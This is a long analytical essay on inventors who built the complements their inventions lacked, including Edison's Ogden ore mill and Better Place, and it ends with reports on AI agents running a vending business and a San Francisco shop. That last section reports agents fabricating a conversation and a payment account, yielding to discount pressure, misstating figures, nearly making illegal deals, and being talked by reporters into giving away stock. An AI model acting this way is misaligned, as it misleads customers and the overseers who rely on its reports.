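That seems right about precision, and Clement's section had already provided evidence for it in 1832. The museum's engine is weaker evidence about cost. According to History Answers' *The first computer*, it has just over 8,000 parts, a third as many as the engine Clement was making. Modern machines can also make matching parts much faster than his men could. A Victorian workshop could have achieved the necessary accuracy and still needed many more years and a fortune to finish.

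Babbage's engine needed a complement he could not get in time, a workshop under his control that could make thousands of accurate parts at a price he could state in advance. Boulton gave Watt something like this at Soho. Babbage was trying to get such a workshop when he asked Clement to move, but he lost the one he had.

### Edison's ore mill at Ogden

By the 1880s, ironworks in the eastern United States were running out of rich local ore and paying heavily to bring it from elsewhere. The hills of New Jersey still held huge amounts of poor ore, which was only a fifth to a quarter iron. The iron was in magnetite, which magnets attract, so Edison planned to grind the rock to powder and pull the magnetite out with electromagnets.

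As with electric lighting, Edison started from the price he had to match and designed his own machinery. IEEE-USA InSight reports that his plan assumed ore would sell for at least $6 a ton.

Mining experts said the scheme was too ambitious when Edison described it in the trade magazine *Iron Age* in 1887, and an editorial in the magazine called it "Edison's Folly". He still put more than a million dollars into a new company, took just over half the shares and offered to guarantee its debts personally. Walter Mallory, a Chicago manufacturer, bought the rights for the Midwest and built the first full-scale separator in Michigan. It failed and left him broke in less than two years, and Edison made him superintendent of the eastern company. After Edison's men surveyed from Canada to North Carolina with a magnetic needle, he chose a mountaintop at Ogden, near Ogdensburg in New Jersey, and told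 shareholders that the land could supply the whole country with ore for seventy years.

At Ogden, workmen used only enough dynamite to bring down the rock face, because energy from dynamite cost far more than energy from coal. A giant steam shovel loaded the boulders onto a small railway, which tipped them between two iron rolls six feet across and fourteen inches apart. The rolls' surfaces moved at nearly a mile a minute, and the rolls' momentum broke a five-ton boulder in a few seconds. A clutch released the drive at the moment of impact so the shock did not reach the engine. Smaller rolls reduced the pieces to about half an inch, the rock dried as it fell down a heated tower, and a last set of rolls ground it to powder.

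The powder then fell in a steady stream past 480 electromagnets, which pulled the magnetite grains slightly aside so that the iron landed on one side of a partition and the sand on the other. Grains with rock still attached went back for more grinding. Four tons of rock yielded about one ton of concentrated ore and three tons of sand, which builders bought.

The first full test, in 1891, failed. Rolls broke loose, the steel conveyors jammed and dust ruined the bearings. Accidents killed six workers according to IEEE-USA InSight, and more according to Invention & Technology. Improving one stage meant adjusting or enlarging the others, which caused new problems, much like Hughes's reverse salients. To fund the work, Edison sold his General Electric shares at the bottom of the depression of 1893. A visiting rubber salesman, Thomas Robins, suggested replacing the steel conveyors with rubber belts.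 The belts solved one of the worst problems, and Robins later built a large company on the idea.

The ore was also hard to sell. Edison had known since 1881 that most furnaces could not use iron powder, which had been a problem at his first small plant, on a Rhode Island beach. Yet he did not find a remedy until the winter of 1896. By then Henry Frick of Carnegie Steel had stopped buying, complaining that the powder either blew off the railway cars or went up the furnace chimney. Edison tried about two hundred glues and learned to press the powder into hard briquettes. In 1897 the Crane Iron Works in Pennsylvania reported that the briquettes gave nearly a third more output than its other ores, and asked for all he could send.

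By the summer of 1898 the machinery was running reliably and the mill was shipping a thousand tons a day. At its most efficient, the mill produced a ton for $4.75, which would have left a profit of $1.75 at the $6.50 price Edison had hoped for. But two brothers had found the Mesabi range in northern Minnesota, where the ore was so rich and near the surface that steam shovels could dig it up ready for the furnace. By 1899 Mesabi ore cost between $2.75 and $3.00 a ton delivered.

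At $3.00, Edison would have lost $1.75 on every ton. He needed four tons of rock for one ton of ore, so to break even he would have had to quarry, crush, dry and separate each ton of rock for less than 75 cents. The sand would have helped a little. Mallory recalled that the few briquettes they could sell went for $3.50 to $3.80.

The mill closed in the autumn of 1899 and ran only once more, the following August, to fill an old order. Edison had paid for most of it himself and spent years paying off the debts. By 1901 it had cost him $2.9 million.

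Invention & Technology argues that shipping rich ore would always have been cheaper than refining poor ore nearby, but its own figures suggest that a mill with costs of $4.75 could have made money before 1898. The magazine more convincingly criticises Edison for ignoring falling prices against his shareholders' advice, which increased the loss.

Edison could supply almost every complement his mill needed except demand. He built fifty cottages with running water and electric light, which attracted the mechanics he had been unable to keep. But he had no influence over the price of ore, and once somebody had found a much better deposit, he lacked ironworks willing to pay $5 or $6 a ton. His lighting system had also cost far more than forecast, but nobody introduced a much cheaper indoor light before it became profitable.

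Magnetic separation eventually became a major industry on the Mesabi range itself. Duluth Seaway Port Authority's *The Taconite Breakthrough* (2020) describes how, between 1955 and 1975, companies there turned to taconite, a hard low-grade rock that they had to crush and concentrate before selling it. *Iron Age* once judged that Edison had been 25 years ahead of his time, but the figure was closer to 55. Even so, Ogden was not a stalled discovery, because its ore cost more than the ore it was meant to replace, and the mill became worth copying only when rich ore was less plentiful.

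### Better Place and the swappable battery

Shai Agassi, a former executive at the software company SAP, launched Better Place in October 2007. Electric cars then took six or seven hours to charge and could go about 100 miles on a charge. Agassi planned for the company to own the batteries. A driver on a long journey would pull into a station, where a robot would remove the flat battery from under the car and fit a charged one in about five minutes. Danish drivers paid a subscription of roughly €200 to €400 a month, depending on how far they drove, which covered the battery, the electricity, their own charging point and use of the stations. Buyers no longer had to pay upfront for the battery, the most expensive part of the car.

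Better Place raised money easily at first. Borup lists $350 million in 2010 from a group led by the bank HSBC, $200 million in 2011 and $100 million in 2012, and puts the total at more than $850 million. The 2011 round valued the company at $2.25 billion. Gardner Web's *EV Promoter, Renault Partner Better Place Collapses* reports the company's own figure for the total as $750 million.

Better Place also got much of the infrastructure and permission it needed. Denmark's largest energy company, which the state owned, became a part-owner, and 52 Danish municipalities worked with Better Place on charging points in public places. By the spring of 2013, Better Place had set up about 1,400 charging points and 17 swap stations in Denmark.

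The number of Israeli stations is less certain. Maital gives 21 by September 2012, GBH's *Can Captain Sunshine Save the Israeli Electric Car Dream* (2013) gives 38, and ISRAEL21c's *How Better Place helped Israel get to a better place* gives 42. The counts may differ partly because the company was still opening stations.

Better Place sold far fewer cars than it had planned. Agassi had promised 5,000 in Israel by the end of 2011, according to *Trailblazing Israeli electric car company* (2013). Smithsonian Magazine's *One Ambitious Electric Car Venture Just Tanked, But Zero-Emissions Vehicles Aren't Dead* reports that the company aimed for 100,000 in Israel and Denmark together by 2010. By May 2013, Better Place and Renault had sold about 1,300, or about $650,000 of investment per car.

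Each station could change twelve batteries an hour. With 38 stations in Israel and 17 in Denmark, the network could have swapped the battery of every car it served in about two hours.

The stations cost far more than planned. InsideEVs' *New Better Place Post-Mortem Pins All Blame on Agassi's Megalomania*, summarising a Fast Company investigation, puts the cost at over $2 million each, at least four times the estimate. The Forward's *What Killed One of Israel's Highest Flying Hi-Tech Start-Ups?* puts it at six times the estimate. But at $2 million each, 55 stations would have cost $110 million, only about an eighth of the money raised.

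Better Place had more than 1,000 staff and was running taxi trials in New York, San Francisco, Japan and the Netherlands. Maital reports that it was spending $1 million a day towards the end. The Forward reports $1 million a month, which looks too low for a company that size.

Drivers did not often need the swap stations. In a large Danish trial covering 900,000 kilometres, more than three quarters of the electricity came from private charging points. *Why did Better Place fail?* (Noel and Sovacool, 2016) concludes that swapping addressed a psychological barrier, the fear of running out of charge, rather than a practical one. Even if that is true, a fear that stops people from buying a car is still a reason to build something that relieves it.

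The bigger difficulty was that swap stations worked only with cars designed for them, and the Renault Fluence Z.E. was the only such model on the market. Better Place also promoted other cars, including the Nissan Leaf and the Tesla Model S, but these had fixed batteries and could use only the charging points.

Israelis found the Fluence clunky and expensive. Many drivers of cars that size got them from their employers with free petrol, so they had nothing to gain from an electric one. One owner got about 75 miles from a charge instead of the promised 100, and the battery fell to under half its rated capacity in less than four years, according to the owner's review of a book on the company in Green Car Reports, *Totaled is the long sad story of Better Place and its failure*.

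Agassi made it harder to recruit other carmakers. General Motors was developing the Chevrolet Volt, which had a petrol engine as well as a battery, and Agassi would not work with any car that had a tailpipe. After a meeting in Detroit, he said the next one would be at Better Place's headquarters, because Better Place would be the more valuable company. Meetings with BMW and Mercedes went badly too. Fast Company blames Agassi almost entirely for the collapse, and the board dismissed him in October 2012.

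But the carmakers had reasons to stay out. A firm that joined would have had to design the underside of its car around another company's battery, and its customers would have depended on that company staying in business. In Teece's terms, the car and the station were co-specialised, so each was worth little without the other. Diem (2013), in *EV Charging Enterprise Better Place Goes Bankrupt*, reports that less than a month before the bankruptcy, Renault's own chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, said that swapping was not the future of electric cars.

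Better Place filed for bankruptcy on 26 May 2013, and its assets sold for less than $500,000. It had built a network, but it could not buy a range of cars that used the network, and it never made its own cars. A better manager would probably have spent the money more slowly and perhaps kept General Motors in talks, but would still have needed several rival carmakers to agree on one kind of battery within about five years.

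Mike Granoff, an early investor who also worked for the company, rejects the idea that Better Place was ahead of its time. He told ISRAEL21c that the company expected good, cheap batteries to take ten years and meant to get ordinary people into electric cars sooner. Batteries did improve, and in the first quarter of 2023, ten years after the company closed, nearly 20 per cent of new cars sold in Israel were electric.

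### Battery swapping in China

Tesla tried battery swapping shortly after Better Place failed. It demonstrated a 90-second swap on stage and built one station between Los Angeles and San Francisco, but drivers showed little interest, and in 2015 Elon Musk told investors that swapping was clearly not very popular. One station was a weak test, because a single place to swap batteries gives drivers little reason to buy a car.

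The Chinese carmaker NIO, which designs its own cars and stations, has gone much further. It opened its 4,000th station and completed its 120 millionth swap on 7 August 2026, according to TechNode's *Nio Crosses 120 Million Battery Swaps as 4,000th Station Enters Service* (2026). Borrás's *Battery swap works* (2026) reports 1,192,221 swaps during the National Day holiday in the first week of October. That is about 42 a day per station, though ordinary weeks are presumably quieter.

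NIO's network shows that robots can change batteries reliably on a large scale, and that drivers will use swap stations when their cars are made for them. NIO avoided the problem that defeated Better Place because it could open its first station without persuading any other carmaker to adopt its battery.

It is less clear that swapping makes money. Gasgoo's *NIO's 9,000th Charging and Swapping Station Goes Online* (2026) reports that William Li, NIO's founder, has said the company will not seek a profit from individual stations in the short term. NIO planned to have more than 4,600 stations by the end of 2026. Gasgoo's *NIO Adds Two Charging and Battery Swap Stations on October 13* (2026) records the 4,178th, which means NIO has opened fewer than three a day since August, when the target required more than five.

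Charging is also getting faster, and if it gets fast enough, it could make NIO's swap stations unnecessary, as Mesabi ore did with Edison's mill at Ogden. NIO can probably afford to run the stations at a loss for longer than Better Place could, because each new one also gives people a reason to buy NIO's cars.

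## What the builders had in common, and how much they really built themselves

Steam engines, electric light, chilled beef, calculating machines, iron ore and electric cars are very different products, but in each of these six ventures somebody tried to organise what the invention lacked. The years in the table run from the plan to the first version that worked at full size.

| Venture | What was missing | How the builders got it | Years to a working system | Outcome |
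|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's engine | Accurate cylinders, skilled workmen, money, time left on the patent | Waited for Roebuck to give up his rights; persuaded Boulton and Parliament; bought cylinders from Wilkinson | 9 (1765–1774) | Nearly 500 engines by 1800 |
| Edison's lighting | Dynamos, cables, meters, electricians, consent to dig | Built factories and a station; trained wiremen; persuaded bankers and aldermen | 4 (1878–1882) | First profit in the sixth year; Edison lost control |
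| Swift's beef | Cold rail cars, ice, cold stores, willing wholesalers | Bought cars; built icing stations and branches; persuaded or undercut wholesalers | About 3 (1875–1878) | $200 million a year by 1903 |
| Babbage's engine | A workshop able to make thousands of accurate parts at a known price | Persuaded the government to pay; bought Clement's work | Never (one section after 11) | Government gave up in 1842 |
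| Edison's ore mill | Crushing and sorting machinery, workers, ironworks that would take powder | Built the mill and cottages; turned the powder into briquettes | 11 (1887–1898) | Closed after costing $2.9 million |
| Better Place | Charging points, swap stations, cars with removable batteries | Built the stations; persuaded investors, councils and Renault | About 5 (2007–2012) | Bankrupt in 2013 |

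The builders who made the most themselves were not the most successful. Edison owned the quarry, the machinery and the workers' cottages at Ogden, and he lost nearly everything he put in. Boulton and Watt left most of the parts to ironmasters and customers for twenty years and prospered. Speed doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures either. Better Place failed, though it had a working network in about half the time Watt took to get one good engine.

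Price explains more about why some succeeded and others failed. Watt's later engine cut a mine's bill for coal and fees by almost half, and Swift's beef cost less to deliver than beef from cattle shipped alive. Edison's light fits less well, because Pearl Street survived despite going far over budget. Among the failures, Ogden's ore cost more than competing ore, hardly anyone wanted a difference engine, and many Israeli drivers already had free petrol.

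### Who did the building

Works in Progress argues that Edison solved over a hundred technical problems to build the system that brought the light bulb to market, and that this was harder than inventing the bulb. He had a lot of help. His glass blower, Böhm, found the pear shape that gave a bent bamboo filament room inside the bulb, and explorers he sent around the world looked for better bamboo. Bankers paid for the experiments and took most of the shares.

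The essay also goes too far when it says that nothing like Edison's power station had existed before. According to Carlson, local businessmen in San Francisco pioneered the central station in 1879, three years before Pearl Street, because few shops or factories could afford their own arc-lighting plant. Even a small plant of four to six lamps cost between $3,000 and $5,000, and a shared station spread the cost over many customers. Carlson credits Charles Coffin of Thomson-Houston, not Edison, with perfecting the idea.

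The person with the technical idea often left the rest to somebody else. Watt had Boulton, Andrew Chase had Swift, and Elihu Thomson had Coffin. Edison tried to do both jobs but managed it for only a few years.

Carlson also doubts that one person directs a company. He sees a firm's decisions as the result of bargaining among groups that each have their own idea of which machines and markets will be profitable. That fits the Edison companies well, since the parent company and the factories disagreed over how fast to sell licences.

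All of these people also relied on an economy that already supplied nearly everything else. Watt could buy iron and coal, and Britain had sixty years' experience of running steam engines. Edison copied the gas industry, whose New York customers were already used to paying for light by the amount they used. Swift had the railways, the stockyards and the telegraph. Each of them also needed legal backing, which came from an Act of Parliament for Watt, a city franchise for Edison and a clause of the Constitution for Swift.

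"Built the system" overstates what these inventors did. They found the few pieces missing from a large working system and supplied them. That was difficult, and the engine, the lamp and the beef would have been of little use without those pieces. But other people were often working on the same problems, as Joel Tiffany was with rail cars and Westinghouse with long-distance current, so if one inventor had failed, another might soon have succeeded.

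### Suppliers who would not believe it

Specialists can usually make a part more cheaply than a newcomer, so it is odd that innovators make so much themselves. Teece argued that they do so because a partner with specialised assets can exploit an innovator who depends on it. The economist Morris Silver gave a different explanation in a 1984 book, which *Economic Change and the Boundaries of the Firm* (Langlois, 1988) discusses alongside Teece's work.

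Silver argues that a really new product needs some parts and services that are also new. The innovator has to explain them to firms with the right skills and persuade those firms to invest. The firms may have to buy equipment that is worthless if the product fails, and they don't share the innovator's confidence, so they ask a high price or refuse. It can then be cheaper to hire people with those skills and tell them what to do, because an employee needs instructions only for the next step, while a contractor needs a full specification of the finished article.

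This forces the innovator to manage work that others would do better. Silver's entrepreneur would rather leave that work to them, but he "cannot, at reasonable cost, convey his implausible" secret to the people best able to act on it. Teece's innovator takes over a supplier to stop somebody else from taking the profit, while Silver's does so because there will be no profit until somebody makes the part.

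*Transaction-cost Economics in Real Time* (Langlois, 1992) turned this into a more general theory. Langlois uses the term "dynamic transaction costs" for the costs of persuading and teaching outsiders, which helped explain why Swift owned so much. These costs are highest for systemic innovations, which require several stages of production to change together. An improvement that affects only one stage is autonomous, and its maker can sell it to whoever runs that stage. Langlois's examples of systemic innovation include refrigerated meat-packing, which he takes from Silver, and the moving assembly line.

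His rule for what a firm does itself compares costs for each activity:

extra cost of doing it in-house = (production cost inside − production cost outside) + (cost of managing it − cost of dealing with outsiders)

The firm keeps the activities for which the total is below zero. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an innovator can make a part for 100 and manage the work for 10, and that a specialist could make it for 80. If explaining the part and persuading the specialist to make it costs 50, buying the part costs 130 and making it in-house costs 110. The innovator should make it, despite being worse at the job. A few years later the specialist understands the part, and dealing with them costs only 5. Buying now costs 85, so the innovator should stop making the part unless practice has brought the in-house cost below 85.

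Integration should therefore tend to fade as outsiders learn, though not always, because the firm learns too. Langlois reports that Silver thought the balance would usually favour outside suppliers. Ford and General Motors show how this can happen. Henry Ford's assembly line let him make parts far more cheaply than he could buy them, but he couldn't quickly teach the method to suppliers, so he made the parts himself. General Motors came later, when the method had spread, and needed to make fewer of its own. In 1981, amid rapid change, IBM assembled its first personal computer almost entirely from bought parts because suppliers already had the skills and IBM did not.

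General Motors' diesel locomotive is a purer case of Silver's problem. The company developed a light, powerful diesel engine in the 1920s and saw that it could pull trains. The makers of steam locomotives had skills General Motors lacked, but they thought the diesel was a bad idea and fought it. So General Motors had to learn to build locomotives, although at first it bought the electrical systems from General Electric and Westinghouse.

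### How the theories fit the six ventures

Edison's lighting fits Silver's account best. Edison's investors would pay for patents but not for factories, and nobody else was going to make meters and underground tubes for a network that did not exist. The Chinese carmaker NIO also fits because, unlike Better Place, it made the cars for its own battery-swap stations.

Watt's engine fits Langlois's account badly. It was as new as Edison's lamp, yet Boulton and Watt bought most of its parts. They could do so because an ironmaster could make a cylinder to a given size without believing in the engine, and because they did the teaching themselves by sending out drawings and erectors. The order of events is also the reverse of the one Langlois describes, since the firm opened its own foundry in 1796, after its suppliers had had twenty years to learn. Teece's theory may explain the foundry better,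 because the patent had only four years left and the partners would soon need another advantage over imitators.

Babbage doesn't fit Silver's explanation either. He had a customer and a capable toolmaker who had already made a working section. He lost the workshop in a quarrel over terms, which is closer to the kind of trouble Teece worried about.

These histories offer little evidence of integration fading. Swift's rivals copied his branch houses, so his integrated system spread over twenty years of learning instead of breaking up. Edison stopped building stations for other towns because he ran out of cash, so his stopping is little evidence of whether the towns had learned to build their own. Integration may take longer to fade. Langlois (2003), in *The vanishing hand*, calls the big integrated firms of Swift's era a "temporary episode" in a longer trend towards specialised firms.

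Silver's account needs a caveat, because the doubters are sometimes right, as the mining experts were about Ogden. Edison could not persuade them and went ahead anyway, which must have felt to him much like the early days of the lamp. Persuasion can also become bluffing. Works in Progress describes how Edison kept his mechanic John Kruesi away from investors because Kruesi would not see the difference between truth and what Edison called "deferred truth". Before he had a lamp fit to manufacture, Edison had promised that his lamp factory would start production. He kept the promise, but the investors could not have known that he would.

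### Inventors who sold their patents

Most inventors built no such system, and many did well. The best evidence on them, from the economic historians Naomi Lamoreaux and Kenneth Sokoloff, counts against the idea that an inventor has to organise a whole system to succeed.

For *Inventive Activity and the Market for Technology in the United States, 1840-1920*, Lamoreaux and Sokoloff (1999) drew random samples of American patents from three two-year periods, about 6,600 in all. They took the 561 inventors in the samples whose surnames began with B and traced every patent each had received in the 25 years before and after, a total of 6,057. They also collected about 4,600 contracts transferring patent rights. The law required buyers to register these "assignments", so the Patent Office's files record a large part of the trade.

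| | 1870–71 | 1890–91 | 1910–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents a year per million Americans | 325 | 360 | 334 |
| Patents assigned, wholly or partly, before they were granted | 18.5% | 29.1% | 30.5% |
| Share of those assignments that went to companies | 23.7% | 47.2% | 64.8% |
| Patents held by inventors with ten or more in their careers | 28.9% | 35.9% | 25.0% |

Before 1843, inventors with ten or more patents received less than 5 per cent of the total. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff link their rise to the growth of a market in which they could sell an idea and move on to the next. Patent agents and lawyers acted as brokers. In a smaller sample of contracts, registered agents handled about a quarter of the assigned patents in 1871 and more than half by 1911. *Intermediaries in the U.S. Market for Technology, 1870-1920* (Lamoreaux and Sokoloff, 2002) argues that this market let inventors leave others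 to develop and sell their inventions.

Inventors who sold to companies were also the most productive. Those who had assigned their sampled patent to a company received an average of 28 patents over a career of about 23 years, compared with about 8 over 13 years for those who had not assigned theirs. The gap already appears in the samples for 1870–71, before companies had large laboratories, but only two inventors in that group had sold to a company, so the pooled figures are more reliable.

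Lamoreaux and Sokoloff looked up these inventors' jobs in city directories and found that the most productive usually did not work for the companies that bought their patents. Of the 168 American residents in the B sample with ten or more patents, 51 dealt with at least four different buyers, and those 51 received 35 per cent of the group's patents. In *Inventors, Firms, and the Market for Technology* (1999), Lamoreaux and Sokoloff argue that, contrary to the usual account, companies had long experience of buying inventions and had to learn how to employ inventors, who resisted signing over their patents and often changed jobs.

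Building a company could leave an inventor less time to invent, as it did for Elmer Sperry, who invented the gyrocompass. *The Decline of the Independent Inventor* (Lamoreaux and Sokoloff, 2005) describes his five years at a Chicago lighting company that bore his name, where business worries took up nearly all his time. He applied for 19 patents there, about half his usual rate. Afterwards he sold inventions to companies that could use them, and when he founded a firm of his own, he moved into a consultant's role as soon as he could.

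The patent figures don't show that Edison or Swift could have sold their ideas instead. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff admit that they cannot firmly establish cause and effect, and a patent sale doesn't show whether anyone used the invention. Their data also don't separate inventions that fitted an existing business from those that needed a new one. That difference probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Silver. Edison's inventions included both kinds. His improved telephone transmitter worked with existing telephone systems, so he sold the patent rights to Western Union and kept the right to manufacture. His lamp, however, had no existing lighting network to plug into.

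It also became harder to make a living by selling inventions. Among "great inventors" (people with entries in the *Dictionary of American Biography*), those with college training in a technical subject received only about 10 per cent of the patents that went to the group born between 1820 and 1845, but about 60 per cent of those that went to the group born between 1865 and 1885. Research had become more expensive, and inventors increasingly tied themselves to one firm. By 1910–11, inventors with ten or more patents were assigning nearly two thirds of them before they were granted, and more than 60 per cent of those assignments went either to large companies or to firms bearing the inventor's own name.

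### What money and organisation could supply

Production capacity was the easiest missing part to get. Every builder with money and a workable design got a factory, a mill or a row of cold stores, including the builders who failed. Tools and materials were nearly as easy. Wilkinson's boring machine solved Watt's problem with cylinders, and Ogden's crushing rolls eventually worked. Builders could get infrastructure too, as long as they could own it and pay for it years before it earned anything.

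Skilled people took longer to train, and extra money did not speed this up much. Watt's erectors needed supervision, Edison's wiremen needed a night school, and Babbage lost his trained men along with Clement's workshop. Their skills depended on the tacit knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor stress.

Finance was another complement inventors needed, and getting it depended on which investors were nearby. In 1910–11, the B inventors around the Great Lakes assigned 31.4 per cent of their patents to companies that bore their own names and 4.1 per cent to large integrated companies. In the Middle Atlantic states the figures were 2.7 and 22.1 per cent. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff cautiously suggest that the regions differed because local investors in cities such as Cleveland backed new firms.

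The builders could create demand only when the product was worth its price. Good terms could take the risk out of trying a product, as Watt did by charging a share of the savings and Edison did by connecting customers for free, but they could not have created a market for the ore from Ogden, which wasn't worth its price.

Getting permission was less predictable because it depended on who had the final say. Edison could win over New York's aldermen but not the British Parliament, and Swift's industry needed a court with authority over the states.

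The hardest complement to secure was the cooperation of firms that had something to lose, and the number of firms needed mattered a great deal. Swift needed only one willing railway to New England and found it, while Better Place needed several rival carmakers and got only one.

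## AI agents put in charge of shops and a café, 2025 and 2026

Better Place needed rival carmakers to redesign their cars around its battery. A small shop needs far less, and its owner can buy or hire nearly all of it, including stock, shelves and staff. That makes a shop an easy first test of whether an AI agent can put together a working business. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up of about ten people, has set up several public tests in which agents have run vending machines in offices, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agents found suppliers, hired staff and dealt with paperwork. The vending business eventually made money, but as of the latest reports neither the shop nor the café had.

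### Project Vend: a fridge in an office

Andon Labs began with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) runs a vending machine business. It was meant to test whether a model could keep working for days or weeks without help, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which describes the first attempt to repeat the exercise with real food and customers. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* notes that models can make a profit in simulations like this by finding the best suppliers.

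The real shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. An agent named Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran it for about a month in the spring of 2025. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices and talk to customers over Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was more text than the model could take in at once. Its email tool could not reach the outside world. Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

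Claudius was good at finding things to sell. When a customer asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch specialities. It also took up a suggestion to sell unusual items by pre-order. But it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. When staff wanted tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and its balance fell most steeply when it bought a large batch to sell at a loss. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that offered the same drink free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

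Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who pressed for one. When an employee pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff made little sense because nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. A year later, another of Andon Labs' agents also stated a sensible policy and did not keep to it.

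At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, then told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never worked out what caused this. It concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. It blamed a lack of suitable tools and, more tentatively, the model's training as a helpful assistant, which may have made it too willing to agree to requests.

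### What fixed the vending business

That December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business grew to four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions in overlapping steps, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. Customers had also begun to tire of badgering Claudius for deals, which would have helped regardless of these changes.

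Still, some of the changes clearly relate to the earlier mistakes. Claudius got a system for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, and could now always see what it had paid for each item, so it was less likely to sell below cost by accident. It could send payment links and collect the money before ordering. It also got a web browser for comparing suppliers and checking delivery times.

Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was forcing Claudius to follow a procedure. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests immediately with a low price and a hopeful delivery date. In the second, its instructions made it look up the price and delivery time before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic compares this to office bureaucracy, where a checklist preserves what earlier staff learned from their mistakes. The comparison suits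 an agent that can't remember its history without notes.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Refunds and store credits give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part. On a $20 item, a 25 per cent discount costs the shop $5 and a refund costs $20, so one extra refund cancels the saving from avoiding four discounts.

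Cash approved roughly eight in nine of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers, turning down more than a hundred. It was also unreliable with figures. In one message it put the gap between sales of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 at $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. On some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic rewrote their instructions.

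Anthropic's explanation is that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and so had many of the same weaknesses. Boulton was useful to Watt partly because he was good at things Watt disliked and did badly, and a second copy of Claudius could not offer that. A third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, worked better, which Anthropic attributes partly to its separate job. Clothius even made a profit on some of the tungsten cubes, which became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave them.

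People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay, so that it would have to check with a human before each purchase. People also stepped in when the agents were about to break the law. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans such contracts. Claudius offered another employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well under California's minimum wage. Both rules were public, and the agents could search the web.

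Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* attack the system in their own newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. So the profits of the second phase depended partly on customers being fairly well behaved by then.

### Andon Market in San Francisco

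In the spring of 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a shop on a public street. It committed to paying $7,500 a month for three years for premises in Cow Hollow, an upscale part of San Francisco, and obtained the permits, according to Accounting Today. It then gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired staff. It worked through email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras.

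Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. It then opened the shop without scheduling anyone to work there (SFist, 2026). The shop stocked games, candles, books and branded goods, some of which Luna over-ordered. Luna forecast a profit within three months. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

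The published figures on the shop's losses are hard to compare. Early on, the founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent about $15,000 on inventory and made $2,000 in sales. Accounting Today put the loss so far at around $13,000, which is the difference between those two numbers. If Andon Labs calculated it that way, the figure leaves out rent and wages. Luna calculated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to cover its monthly costs, and the rent alone is about $250 a day.

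By mid-September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to the news site SFGate, which visited the shop and is quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Rent for the five and a half months since opening would come to about $41,000, slightly more than the budget had fallen. Either sales had covered every expense except the rent, which seems very unlikely, or Andon Labs was paying the rent from another account, in which case the shop had cost its owners about $80,000. SFGate also found that sales were far below the cost of running the model.

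The latest figure comes from a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December 2026. The screen at the till shows $26,247.21 with no explanation. If this is the money left, the budget fell by another $34,000 in eleven weeks, much faster than before. If it is total sales, the shop has taken in only a little over $100 a day since it opened.

The photograph also lists the model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released less than a month earlier. Nearly everything known about Luna's performance therefore dates from when it ran on an older model.

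### How Luna came to dismiss a worker

In August, newspapers and websites reported that, for the first time, an AI had fired a human. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before and then lost track of it. It sent warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its records for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Stan, Petersson told an interviewer that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner".

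Luna had less say in the decision than the headlines suggested, and legally could not have made it. Andon Labs employs the shop's workers itself and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. This arrangement also makes the experiment a weaker test of whether an agent can build an organisation, because Luna has never had to persuade anyone to rely on it for wages.

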